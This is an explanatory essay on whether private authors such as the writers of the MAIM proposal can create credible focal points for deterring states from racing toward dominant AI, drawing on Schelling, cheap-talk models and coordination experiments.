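# Whether non-state authors can create credible focal points for interstate deterrence

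## What did Schelling mean by focal points and commitment?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. Between states, the threats normally come from governments, which command the forces that would carry them out and face the consequences if they do. Since 2025, some researchers, former executives and AI safety advocates have published deterrence regimes of their own. They are non-state authors, meaning that they publish strategy without authority to speak or act for a government. Former officials count too, however senior they were.

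The leading current case is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects that pursue it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) modelled MAIM on the Cold War nuclear standoff.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. None of them commands missiles or a cyber unit. Yet they wrote that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, and that for it to have its steadying effect "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". If they are right, a well-targeted publication might do much to produce that effect. But if states must also bind themselves to acts they would rather avoid, a publication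 cannot make that commitment for them. The American economist Thomas Schelling treated both problems, shared recognition and commitment, in neighbouring chapters of one book.

### Focal points

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, started with people who want the same thing but cannot talk to each other. In his best-known puzzle, two people must meet in New York on a given day without having agreed on a place or time and with no way to contact each other. Schelling put this to a group of people, mostly around New Haven, Connecticut. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The sample was unscientific, as Schelling acknowledged, but luck does not explain the result, because the city has thousands of street corners and the day has 1,440 minutes.

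Other puzzles gave similar results. Of 42 people trying to match a partner's call of heads or tails, 36 chose heads. When people had to split $100 into two piles the same way as a partner, 36 out of 41 split it evenly. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that each person picks because each expects the others to expect it.

Coordinating on a choice is different from guessing what most people like. Schelling reported that people asked to name a number tend to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When they are trying to name the same number as everyone else, they say 1 far more often, because there are many favourite numbers but only one smallest positive number. Uniqueness therefore matters as well as prominence. Schelling also told some respondents to find each other on a map with a single house and many crossroads. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who went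 to a crossroads each went to a different one.

Prominence also depends on the audience. In Steelman's 2005 interview, *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling explained the choice of Grand Central. In the 1950s most students in New England attended single-sex colleges, couples often met in New York, and their trains all ran to that station. When he asked later students the question, they almost never gave the same answer. A landmark that seems obvious to its author may not be obvious to readers in another country or decade.

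Each person must also be confident that the other has noticed the landmark, and that the other is equally confident in return. Game theorists call the full version common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Schelling's example was a riotous mob whose leaders the police have taken away. Nobody wants to be the only one to charge, so the mob waits for an incident, which works as a signal because everyone sees it and sees everyone else seeing it. A private note to each rioter would be much less effective. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the same requirement for MAIM, writing that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. An open publication partly meets this requirement because both governments can read it, but each may still doubt that the other has read it and takes it seriously.

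Schelling also tested focal points among players whose interests conflict, since they would be of limited use for deterrence if they worked only among friends. Three players, A, B and C, each write down the three letters in some order. If the lists agree, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the next $2 and the last $1; if they differ, nobody gets anything. Alphabetical order is bad for C, but 14 of the 16 people in C's position wrote ABC, as did 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. Drawing one player at random from each group would give a matching trio about 55 per cent of the time, against less than 3 per cent by chance. In a weaker version, two partners each chose heads or tails; matching on heads paid one partner $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails did the reverse. The same calculation gives a match 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. People will accept a focal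 point that pays them less, but how reliably they do so varies a good deal with how strongly it stands out.

Underneath these games lies the idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a small example. Two people each decide whether to be friendly or aggressive:

| | Other is friendly | Other is aggressive |
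|---|---|---|
| You are friendly | 50 each | You get 0, other gets 40 |
| You are aggressive | You get 40, other gets 0 | 20 each |

Mutual friendliness is an equilibrium because a player who alone turns aggressive drops from 50 to 40. Mutual aggression is also an equilibrium, since a player who alone turns friendly drops from 20 to 0. The payoffs don't determine which of the two the players will reach. Equilibrium selection is the problem of how parties come to expect one equilibrium when several are possible, and a focal point is one answer to it.

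Schelling thought limits in war worked as focal points. The line between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons had authority because each side expected the other to recognize it. Some strategists disagreed, arguing that the distinction had become pointless because by 1960 armies could use small nuclear weapons much like other weapons. But a limit set at a particular size of explosion would be one of many possible limits, and the two sides would have no reason to settle on it. A red line, meaning a stated threshold whose crossing is supposed to bring a response, also needs to be one that each side expects the other to recognize. Schelling added that the United States could strengthen the nuclear line by talking and acting as though it were real, or weaken it by treating nuclear shells as just another weapon. He thought even long discussion of a test ban would probably strengthen it. Talk alone can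 therefore affect a limit, though he was writing here about talk by governments.

### Commitment

A commitment is a step that prevents the person who takes it from backing out later, or penalizes him if he does. Schelling illustrated this with the sale of a house. The seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so the buyer's mere claim that his limit is $16,000 won't convince him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then bring his total to more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 becomes his real limit. The seller can accept $16,000, lose the sale, or try to buy off the third party, a loophole Schelling noted.

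Threats need commitment for a related reason. In one of Schelling's games, one side moves first and may take a forbidden step. If it does, the other side can let the step pass, which leaves the mover with 2 and the threatener with 1, or punish it, which leaves both with 0. If the mover holds back, it gets 1 and the threatener gets more than 1. Once the mover has taken the step, punishing it would only reduce the threatener's payoff from 1 to 0. The mover can work this out, so it takes the step. But if the threatener has committed itself beforehand, so that it must punish, the mover is choosing between 0 and 1, and it holds back. The threat has become credible, meaning that its target believes the threatener would carry it out. Because the mover holds back, neither side suffers the losses that punishment would bring.

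Some announcements that sound like threats need no commitment. Schelling preferred to call an announcement a "warning" when the speaker would want to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is warning him, while one who says he will shoot is threatening him. Much of the argument over MAIM depends on this distinction. Hendrycks and colleagues write as though a threatened state would carry out sabotage because it would plainly serve the state's survival. On that reading, they are pointing out an incentive that already exists. But if sabotage could start a war, a government might prefer, when the time came, to let the rival project continue, so it would need commitment to make the threat credible. Even with a warning, the target has to be persuaded that the incentive is real, and an outsider has no special knowledge of what a government would do in a crisis.

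States can commit themselves by staking their reputation in public or by stationing troops where they cannot escape an attack. A legislature can limit what its negotiators can agree to, and a government can hand the decision to a commander or an ally whose resolve is in less doubt. In each case, the party making the threat gives up some of its own freedom. Schelling remarked that nations have no simple, universal way of doing this, and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or unsure. He thought the United States of his day had failed to find a persuasive commitment to massive retaliation against certain kinds of aggression, even though it had the bombers.

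### The mediator and the bystander

Schelling gave outsiders a role. In one of his puzzles, a man has lost $16 and another has found it, and the house rules let them keep it only if their separately written claims total no more than $16. They quarrel, and the house stops them from communicating. A well-known and respected mediator then suggests to each man that the owner take $11 and the finder $5, makes sure each knows that the other is hearing the same suggestion, and leaves. All 15 respondents, eight playing the owner and seven the finder, wrote down exactly that division. The sample was tiny, and the respondents were answering a questionnaire with no real money at stake. Still, the mediator could offer no reward and make no threat, and the finders accepted $5 after initially wanting half.

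Later in the book Schelling wrote more generally that where no focal point is apparent, a mediator "can create one by his power to make a dramatic suggestion". His next example was a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander's directions have only the power of suggestion, but the drivers obey, including those held back, because even they get home sooner than if the jam continued. Similarly, in the "fact-finding" reports that outsiders write in labour and other disputes, the facts seemed to Schelling to matter less than the specific proposal that came with them.

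An outsider can create a focal point only under certain conditions, and Myerson illustrates the hardest of them with a game in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*. Strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle and each writes down one name. If all the names agree, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200; otherwise nobody gets anything. If someone walks in and puts a crown on one player's head, the players may well all write that player's name. Myerson then changes the payoffs so that each player earns $100 whenever anyone writes that player's name. Now everybody writes their own name, and the crown makes no difference. An outsider can help people choose among equilibria but cannot make them settle on something that is not one. A proposal for deterrence therefore fails, however prominent it becomes, if it relies on a punishment that the threatening state would not carry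 out.

Myerson is also stricter than Schelling about who can make the suggestion. Where people have settled into a bad equilibrium, Myerson argues, only someone they perceive as an authority or leader can shift their expectations to a better one. The bystander in the traffic jam has no such standing, but the two claims are probably compatible, because the drivers have no settled pattern to give up and will take any direction. It should therefore be easier for an outsider to guide people who have not yet settled on a pattern than to change one they already follow. Competing suggestions also make coordination harder. When Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without communicating, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most went back to an even split.

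Outsiders have a different role in Schelling's account of commitment, where the parties themselves hand over the stake or the authority. Someone holds the house buyer's bet, an insurance company can threaten to sue where its client could not, and an arbitrator can impose a settlement. A stranger who announces that the buyer will pay no more than $16,000 does not change what the buyer will pay. Similarly, an author who announces what a state will sabotage does not commit the state until the state does something to back the announcement.

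### Levels of uptake

What a state does about an outside idea comes in degrees, and loose talk of governments "adopting" a proposal hides them. Suppose a retired admiral publishes an article urging the government to treat any rival submarine north of a certain strait as grounds for cutting the rival's seabed cables. Six levels of uptake are possible:

1. Mention. The defence minister, facing a question in parliament, says she has read the article.
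2. Borrowed wording. The ministry's annual review uses the admiral's phrase for the line but promises nothing.
3. Official process. The ministry orders a study of the line, or puts it on the agenda for talks with the rival.
4. Declared policy. The head of government announces that a crossing will lead to the cutting of cables.
5. Plans and capabilities. The navy buys the ships, trains the crews and writes the orders.
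6. Recognition by the rival. The rival's government, perhaps while protesting, tells its captains to stay south of the strait.

A government can abandon anything on the first three levels with few consequences. Serious commitment starts at the fourth, where the government puts its reputation at risk. The fifth can add to that commitment by giving the government the means to act and perhaps by taking some decisions out of its control. The sixth concerns the other side's expectations and can be reached before the others. A rival that mistakes the article for official policy might respect the line, or arm against it, before the minister has read the article.

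The nuclear case shows how hard it is to judge the top of the scale. Schelling told Steelman that the Eisenhower administration had repeatedly described nuclear weapons as being like any others, but that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations held the opposite view and their statements helped build the taboo on using them. Those statements are a fair example of the fourth level. For the sixth, he pointed to the Soviet Union, which fought in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons when nobody was sure that it shared the taboo. This is some evidence that the taboo restrained Moscow, but Moscow may have had other reasons for holding back, and outsiders cannot tell the reason from the restraint alone.

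## In theory, can an author who commits nothing change what states do?

Authors who propose a red line risk at most their own reputation, and no state loses anything if the proposal turns out to be empty. Game theorists call such proposals cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as costless, nonbinding and unverifiable messages. Farrell and Rabin argued that such messages can still matter. Talk does not change payoffs directly, but people who believe it may act differently, and their actions do change payoffs.

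A published plan for deterrence might change a rival's estimate of the chance of sabotage, help two states settle on the same red line, or change how states classify sabotage and so how they respond to it. Each effect depends on its own conditions, which are easiest to see in small games. The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody knows what a superpower would gain or lose.

### Changing the estimate of sabotage

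Suppose a state must decide whether to race for a dominant lead in AI. Holding back pays it 0. Racing pays G if nobody interferes and −L if a rival sabotages the project. If the state puts the chance of sabotage at p, racing is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so the state holds back only if

p > G / (G + L).

In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) derived a threshold of the same form for an attacker facing an alliance that might retaliate. With G = 10 and L = 5, the threshold is 10/15, or 2/3.

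Now suppose the state is unsure whether its rival is willing to sabotage. It starts at even odds and assumes that a willing rival would certainly act and an unwilling one never would. The rival's government then issues an official warning of a kind that willing governments issue three times as often as unwilling ones. The odds that the rival is willing rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75, and the state holds back. Suppose instead that a private strategist publishes a book with the same message. The book would be almost as likely to appear if the government were unwilling, so we can set the ratio at 1.1. The probability rises only to 0.52, and the state races, as it would have without the book.

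If a state starts from even odds, the ratio would have to exceed 2. A book with a ratio of 1.1 could change a state's decision only if the state's estimate already lay between about 0.645 and 0.667. Eight such books, if independent, would have a combined ratio of about 2.1, but strategists who read and cite one another are hardly independent.

The threshold also depends on how much sabotage hurts:

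| Loss from sabotage (L), with G = 10 | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |

L measures a racing state's loss from sabotage compared with holding back. As L approaches 0, the threshold approaches G/G, or 1. If sabotage only returns the state to where it would have been had it held back, it loses nothing by trying and will race unless it is certain to fail. Convincing a government that sabotage is likely but mild will therefore not deter it.

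When a state would lose more by getting caught, a much lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, includes a case in which the loss from getting caught is a little over twice the gain from cheating. A 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time is then enough to remove the profit from cheating, even though a state that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

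Part of the reason an official warning would have a ratio of 3 and a book a ratio of 1.1 is what speakers want their listeners to believe. In Farrell and Rabin's simplest example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company must decide whether to give her a demanding job. If she would enjoy the job only if her ability were high, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. If she wants the job either way because it pays better, she will claim high ability regardless, and the company learns nothing.

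*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the intermediate case, in which an informed speaker wants to exaggerate somewhat. Such a speaker can still convey some information if the message is vague. In the standard version of the model, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A speaker who always wants the listener to believe a figure 0.1 too high can credibly report only whether the truth lies above or below 0.3. A speaker who wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more cannot credibly report anything.

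People who write deterrence plans are mostly like the Sally who wants the job regardless, since they want the rival to expect sabotage whether or not their government would order it. They also tend to lack the private knowledge of the government's intentions that the speaker in these models has. A former official may have some, which is one reason to put the ratio a little above 1.

Outsiders can, however, offer evidence that readers can check. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. An engineer's published analysis of how to disable a data centre's cooling system might persuade a rival government that sabotage could work, whatever it thinks of the engineer. But the government would still have to guess whether anyone would order the sabotage.

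Governments can convey their intentions better because they can send costly signals. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can tie hands, by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning, or sink costs, by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind. He conceded that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case, so a ratio of 3 is more realistic than certainty. Authors can also sink costs, for example by giving up a career to campaign for a proposal, but that is evidence of their own conviction, and the rival wants to know about the government's.

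A state's words can carry information even when speaking has no direct downside. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* analyses a state that speaks up for a weaker "protégé". Its support may embolden the protégé to take risks, and the state may then have to intervene, so a state that did not mean what it said would have reason to keep quiet. A think tank's promise of support is unlikely to embolden a government in this way.

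### Settling on the same red line

Suppose now that two states, A and B, both want a red line, and that each would obey and enforce a line if the other adopted it too. Line 1 might forbid fully autonomous AI research, and line 2 might forbid training runs above a certain size. A prefers line 1 and B prefers line 2, but neither gains anything if they adopt different lines.

| | B adopts line 1 | B adopts line 2 |
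|---|---|---|
| A adopts line 1 | A gets 4, B gets 3 | 0 each |
| A adopts line 2 | 0 each | A gets 3, B gets 4 |

Let q be the probability that a state assigns to the other adopting line 1. For A, line 1 is worth 4q and line 2 is worth 3(1 − q), so A adopts line 1 if q > 3/7, or about 0.43. B gains less from line 1, so it adopts that line only if 3q > 4(1 − q), which means q > 4/7, or about 0.57.

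If each state starts out thinking the other is equally likely to adopt either line, A adopts line 1, B adopts line 2 and both get nothing, even though each acts sensibly given its beliefs. A widely read proposal for line 1 could prevent this. A already thinks B is likely enough to adopt line 1 for A to adopt it too. B's belief that A will adopt line 1 has to rise only from 0.5 to just over 0.57, and B has reason to raise it because it knows that A has read the same proposal, likes line 1 anyway and expects B to realise this. B doesn't have to think the author is honest, well informed or right.

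B ends up with 3, less than it hoped for. But the game also has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, with A picking line 1 four times in seven and B three times in seven. They match only 49 per cent of the time and average about 1.7 each, so B is better off accepting the proposal.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams built a theory of law on this mechanism in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). He argued that a legal rule can change behaviour apart from any penalty, because people learn from it what others are likely to do. He made the same claim about messages from private speakers. In his example, two people lose each other in a town with three possible meeting places, and each knows that the other reads the local paper. That morning's front page had a story about one of the three places. McAdams suggests that both will probably go there, even though the reporter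 did not intend to help anyone meet. The speaker needs no moral authority, and readers need not even believe the story. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, later found some support for the theory in the laboratory.

McAdams thought that law often has an advantage over private speech because it is better publicised and stands out more. If people must choose among three systems of measurement that each already have many endorsements, one more private endorsement will probably have no effect, while a single official one may settle the matter. But McAdams noted that if several local governments endorse different systems and only one religious leader speaks up, people may follow the religious leader. By the same reasoning, a private strategist has the best chance of changing what states do when governments are silent or contradict one another.

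When states with conflicting interests talk to each other directly, each tends to argue for the outcome it prefers. Farrell and Rabin compare the result to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell 1987) showed that players in games of this kind cannot achieve complete coordination through their own talk if their interests conflict even slightly. A single message from an outsider avoids that contest, but states may then dispute whose side the outsider is on.

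An outsider who can speak to each side separately can do still more. In the 1970s the game theorist Robert Aumann described correlated equilibrium, in which a device or mediator sends each player a recommendation and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. In the red-line game, a public coin toss between the two lines would give each state an average payoff of 3.5.

A mediator who advises two states privately can get them a better average result than a public coin toss. Suppose two states can each push ahead or hold back. If both hold back they get 6 each, if both push they get 0, and if one pushes alone it gets 7 and the other gets 2. A public coin toss over who may push gives each an average of 4.5. Now suppose a mediator picks at random, with equal probability, among three outcomes (both hold back, only A pushes, only B pushes) and tells each state only its own part. A state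 told to hold back knows the other is equally likely to be holding back or pushing, so obeying gives it 4 on average and pushing gives it 3.5. A state told to push knows the other is holding back, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by refusing. Both states therefore obey, and each averages 5. Authors cannot do this in print, because both governments read the same words. Experts who meet the two governments in private might come closer, if both trusted them.

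For deterrence, McAdams's most suggestive case is medieval Iceland. For several hundred years its courts ruled on disputes and set penalties, but no police or sheriffs enforced the rulings. The winner had to gather his kin and use force. A ruling still helped him by making it easier to rally allies and by giving the loser's allies an excuse to stay at home.

McAdams explains this partly with a game in which each side can fight or give way. Each side gets 2 if it fights and the other gives way, 1 if both give way, 0 if it gives way to a fighter, and −2 if both fight. A player should give way once he thinks the other is more than one-third likely to fight, and both sides learn from a ruling which of them people now expect to fight. The court influenced the use of threats that others were able and willing to carry out, without threatening anyone itself. Almost everyone paid attention to what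 it announced, which is an advantage few strategists have.

A focal point can fail even when everyone notices it. McAdams points out that drivers respect a white line that is somewhat off-centre but will ignore one that leaves no room for a car. In *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, a review of McAdams's later book, Eric Posner wrote that game theory is good at showing that cooperation is consistent with rationality, but less good at showing that rationality entails it. Similarly, the red-line game shows that a text could supply the missing beliefs, but it cannot predict that any particular text will.

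### Changing what sabotage counts as

The red-line game also depends on the assumption that each state would enforce the line. Suppose a rival's project threatens a state with a harm H of 8, and sabotage would avert it. If the rival retaliates, the saboteur would lose C = 20. If the chance of retaliation is r, sabotage is worth carrying out only when H > rC, or r < 8/20 = 0.4. At r = 0.5 the expected loss is 10, more than the harm averted. The rival can make the same calculation, so the threat of sabotage is not credible.

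An author might try to lower r, the chance of serious retaliation. States expect to spy on each other, and when they catch a spy they usually protest and expel a few diplomats. If governments came to see sabotage of AI projects similarly, r might fall to 0.3. The expected cost would then be 6, and the threat would be credible even though nobody had bought a weapon or signed anything. McAdams offers some theoretical support for this, arguing that labels can create new strategies. A government that recognises only "attacks" can only decide whether to retaliate against attacks in general. If it has a separate category for disabling a dangerous AI project, it can respond to that differently.

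However, the likely target has a strong incentive to reject the category. If it announces that it will treat sabotage as an act of war, and its rival believes this enough to keep r above 0.4, it can race unopposed and get 10. If it accepts that sabotage is tolerable, it has to hold back and gets 0.

If states do not know which of them will be ahead, whether they accept the idea depends on how much they would lose by trailing compared with what they would gain by leading. Suppose that without it, the leading state gains 10 and the trailing state loses 8, while with it both hold back and get 0. A state then prefers to do without it if its chance of leading exceeds 8/18, or about 0.44. If two rivals agree on the odds, their chances add up to 1, so at least one is above that figure and will object. If the trailing state lost 15 instead, the figure would rise to 0.6, and two evenly matched states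 might both accept.

A target that rejects the label might still find retaliation awkward. McAdams observes that people who do not share a moral view will often give way when they expect others to act on it. If allies and neutral states regarded retaliation as excessive, the target might protest an act of sabotage loudly but not retaliate. But the target would decide this for itself after the sabotage, so the saboteur would have to guess its response beforehand.

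Hendrycks and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by arguing that H is very large, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. If H exceeds C, sabotage is worthwhile even when retaliation is certain, so attitudes need not change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives grounds for doubting this. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and the United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so C could be enormous too. If sabotage works only half the time, the expected harm averted falls from 8 to 4, and the limit on r falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

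### Where one choice is always better

All these routes work through beliefs about what others will do, but sometimes those beliefs make no difference. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. For an AI race, suppose each state gets 7 if both pause and 6 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. If B pauses, A gets 8 by racing and 7 by pausing. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, so no text can change A's choice by changing what A expects of B. A promise by B to pause wouldn't help either. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. B's promise is not self-committing, because B also does better by racing whatever A does.

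Describing the danger more vividly may not help either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which waiting does not reduce the chance of a global disaster, so the disaster's severity has no effect on the threshold for deploying a risky system. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. I is the cost of the attempt, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy and D the damage if it does not. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the required prize from 12 to 102. Fear of damage restrains the attacker because the victim can hit back. The paper assumes that an AI race has no equivalent threat of retaliation, which MAIM attempts to supply.

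Whether words can help therefore depends on which game the states are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some researchers see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause if it could be sure that the other would. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game of this kind, in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, he gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter will do so exceeds 7/8, a much higher threshold than the 4/7 in the red-line game.

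Aumann doubted that the hunters could persuade each other to hunt stag, since each wants the other to do so whatever he plans to do himself. Farrell and Rabin thought this objection had merit but suspected that talk would help a good deal. An outsider who gains nothing from a broken promise is less open to Aumann's objection, but still has to make each side more than 7/8 confident that the other will cooperate. Even a well-designed agreement does not remove the problem, because both mutual compliance and mutual advancement can be equilibria in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

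### Persuading a government to commit

Authors can also try to persuade their own government to change the payoffs. Suppose the state in the earlier example, which weighs a harm of 8 against a loss of 20 from retaliation, has publicly promised to sabotage any project that crosses a line, and would lose 6 in reputation if it failed to act. The payoff from sabotage is still 8 − 20r, but the payoff from doing nothing is now −6, so the state acts if r < 14/20, or 0.7. The promise has raised the limit from 0.4 to 0.7 without changing how other states regard sabotage. Political scientists call such a loss an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models it as growing as a public confrontation goes on.

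Authors can also try to convince their government that the harm is real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. A government that sees only a one-in-four chance that the harm is real will count it as 2 rather than 8, and will not risk sabotage if the chance of retaliation exceeds 0.1. The paper adds that such complacency may make preventive war less likely, so an author who dispels it could both strengthen deterrence and raise the risk of war.

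Outsiders can also help design a commitment. Aambø's model shows how much a voting rule can matter. Suppose four allies must decide together whether to retaliate, and each would vote to do so with probability 0.8. If they need unanimity, they retaliate 41 per cent of the time, and if three votes are enough, 82 per cent. An attacker whose threshold for being deterred is a 2/3 chance of retaliation would therefore be deterred only under the three-vote rule. The calculation treats the votes as independent, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely among real allies.

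But governments may not want to bind themselves. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the risk of war is greater. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War history that states avoid tying their hands because they fear a binding commitment will drag them into the wrong war. If he is right, governments are especially reluctant to adopt the binding red lines that some authors call for.

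Commitment may also fail to convince the other side. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, and they also find problems with costly signals. A state with overwhelming power might not be deterred by damage to its reputation, and the leaders who made a promise might change their minds or leave office. A change of leaders could also undermine a threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest suggest stronger measures, such as keeping a large stock of American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

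Urging a government in public can even weaken deterrence. Suppose a proposal becomes so well known that a willing government would endorse it with probability 0.6 and an unwilling one with probability 0.2. If a rival initially puts the chance that the government is willing at 0.5, an endorsement raises that estimate to 0.75. Silence lowers it to one-third (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8)). Before the proposal appeared, silence would have meant little, because nobody expected a response.

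## Do people in experiments follow an outsider's suggestion?

In theory, an outsider's suggestion can help people who want to coordinate but disagree about how. This is hard to test outside experiments, because people who make suggestions usually have some authority or can punish those who ignore them. An experimenter can remove both the authority and the threat of punishment, then count how many people still follow the suggestion.

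### A spinner and a blackboard

An experiment by McAdams and Nadler came close to testing a private author's situation. They recruited 103 students for a hawk/dove game, in which each player either insists or gives way. If one player insisted and the other gave way, the first earned $2 and the second earned nothing. If both gave way, they earned $1 each, and if both insisted, they lost $1 each. Eight of the students served as leaders, and the rest played about nine rounds, facing a different anonymous opponent each time.

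Some groups played without any message. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round to pick which player should insist and which should give way. In the remaining groups, a student leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The leaders got the job by winning a lottery or by scoring highest in a quiz about a recent election. McAdams and Nadler privately told the leaders what to write, so that their messages matched the spinner's, and told the players they were free to ignore the messages.

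| Source of the suggestion | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The figure for "none" is the share of choices that would have matched the recommendation by accident. All three sources raised that share by more than chance would explain. The quiz winners also did better than the spinner, but the gap between the two types of leader could easily be luck. The spinner's effect was 14 points, more than half of the quiz winners' 25. Everyone knew the spinner was random, but each player also knew that the opponent had seen it.

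The game's payoffs made it easy for the spinner to influence players, however. With these payoffs, a player should give way if the opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to insist, and should insist otherwise. A player who has no idea what the opponent will do is indifferent between the two, so a slight change in expectations is enough to decide the choice. A suggestion would have to change expectations much more to sway a government that is already 90 per cent sure its rival will back down.

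Afterwards the players rated the fairness of their opponents' choices on a seven-point scale. Choices that followed the recommendation averaged 5.3 and choices that went against it averaged 4.5. Within an hour, players had come to see following an arbitrary suggestion as somewhat fairer than ignoring it, and they particularly disliked opponents who insisted when the recommendation was that they give way.

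The students in that experiment heard nothing about law. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler (2008) asked 361 online volunteers to imagine that a thief had stolen their kitten and a stranger called Morgan had bought it in good faith. Each side had to insist on keeping the cat or give in, without knowing what the other would do. Some volunteers read that an old court ruling made Morgan the owner, although neither side could afford to sue and the police would not act. Others read that no court had ever decided the question.

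In one version, if both sides insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter that might destroy it, which counted as a loss of $200 for each side. The ruling cut the share of volunteers who insisted from 44 to 27 per cent. In the other version, the cat would go to a responsible stranger, which was worth $50 to each side and made insisting the better choice whatever Morgan did. In that version, 66 per cent insisted without the ruling and 64 per cent with it. The focal point theory predicts this difference between the two versions, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the stakes were hypothetical. In a second experiment, 92 law students negotiated an imaginary contract, and a default legal rule again served as a focal point.

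The volunteers also gave reasons for their choices. The 97 who said they had chosen what they deserved almost entirely ignored the ruling and the danger to the cat. A government that regards advanced AI as its sovereign right may be similarly hard to influence.

### Advice that players learn to ignore

Economists had already been testing "recommended play" for some time, often in games where the players have little conflict of interest. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) used such games in *Credible assignments in coordination games*. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* built on their work, using a version of the stag hunt. Without a recommendation, most players failed to reach the outcome that was best for everyone. When they were advised to aim for it, most always did.

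Players are more selective when a suggestion is less obviously good for them. In *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, Brandts and Macleod suggested moves in games with several equilibria. They found that behaviour also depended on what players would get if somebody departed from the plan. In two-stage games, their results supported the view that an equilibrium is stable if it contains no empty threats, meaning that all players would still want to do their part when their turn came.

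Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, varied the quality of the advice. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates, played a game in which each person could cooperate or defect. If both cooperated they got 7 points each, and if both defected they got nothing. A player who defected alone got 9 and left the other with 3. In half of the 40 rounds, a computer privately recommended a move to each player. Everyone knew how often it would recommend each combination of moves, and each group used one of four schemes:

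| What the computer recommended | Average points if both obeyed | Does it pay to obey an obedient partner? | Actually obeyed | Expected if players ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, only A defects or only B defects, equally often | 6.3 | Yes | 73% | 53% |
| Only A defects or only B defects, equally often | 6.0 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| One defects (80%) or both defect (20%) | 4.8 | Yes | 54% | 48% |
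| Both cooperate (80%) or one defects (20%) | 6.8 | No | 60% | 58% |

The last scheme offered the highest payoff, but players learned to ignore it. A player told to cooperate knew there was an eight in nine chance that the other had received the same advice. If the other obeyed, defecting earned 8 points on average and cooperating about 6.6. By the last five rounds, players obeyed 51 per cent of the time. A proposal that two states both stop at some line has the same weakness if each would gain by crossing it while the other held back.

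The third scheme failed for another reason. Players did gain by obeying it if their partners obeyed too, but they would then have earned less than the 5.4 points they could expect by playing without advice. Many disobeyed, which left their partners almost no reason to obey.

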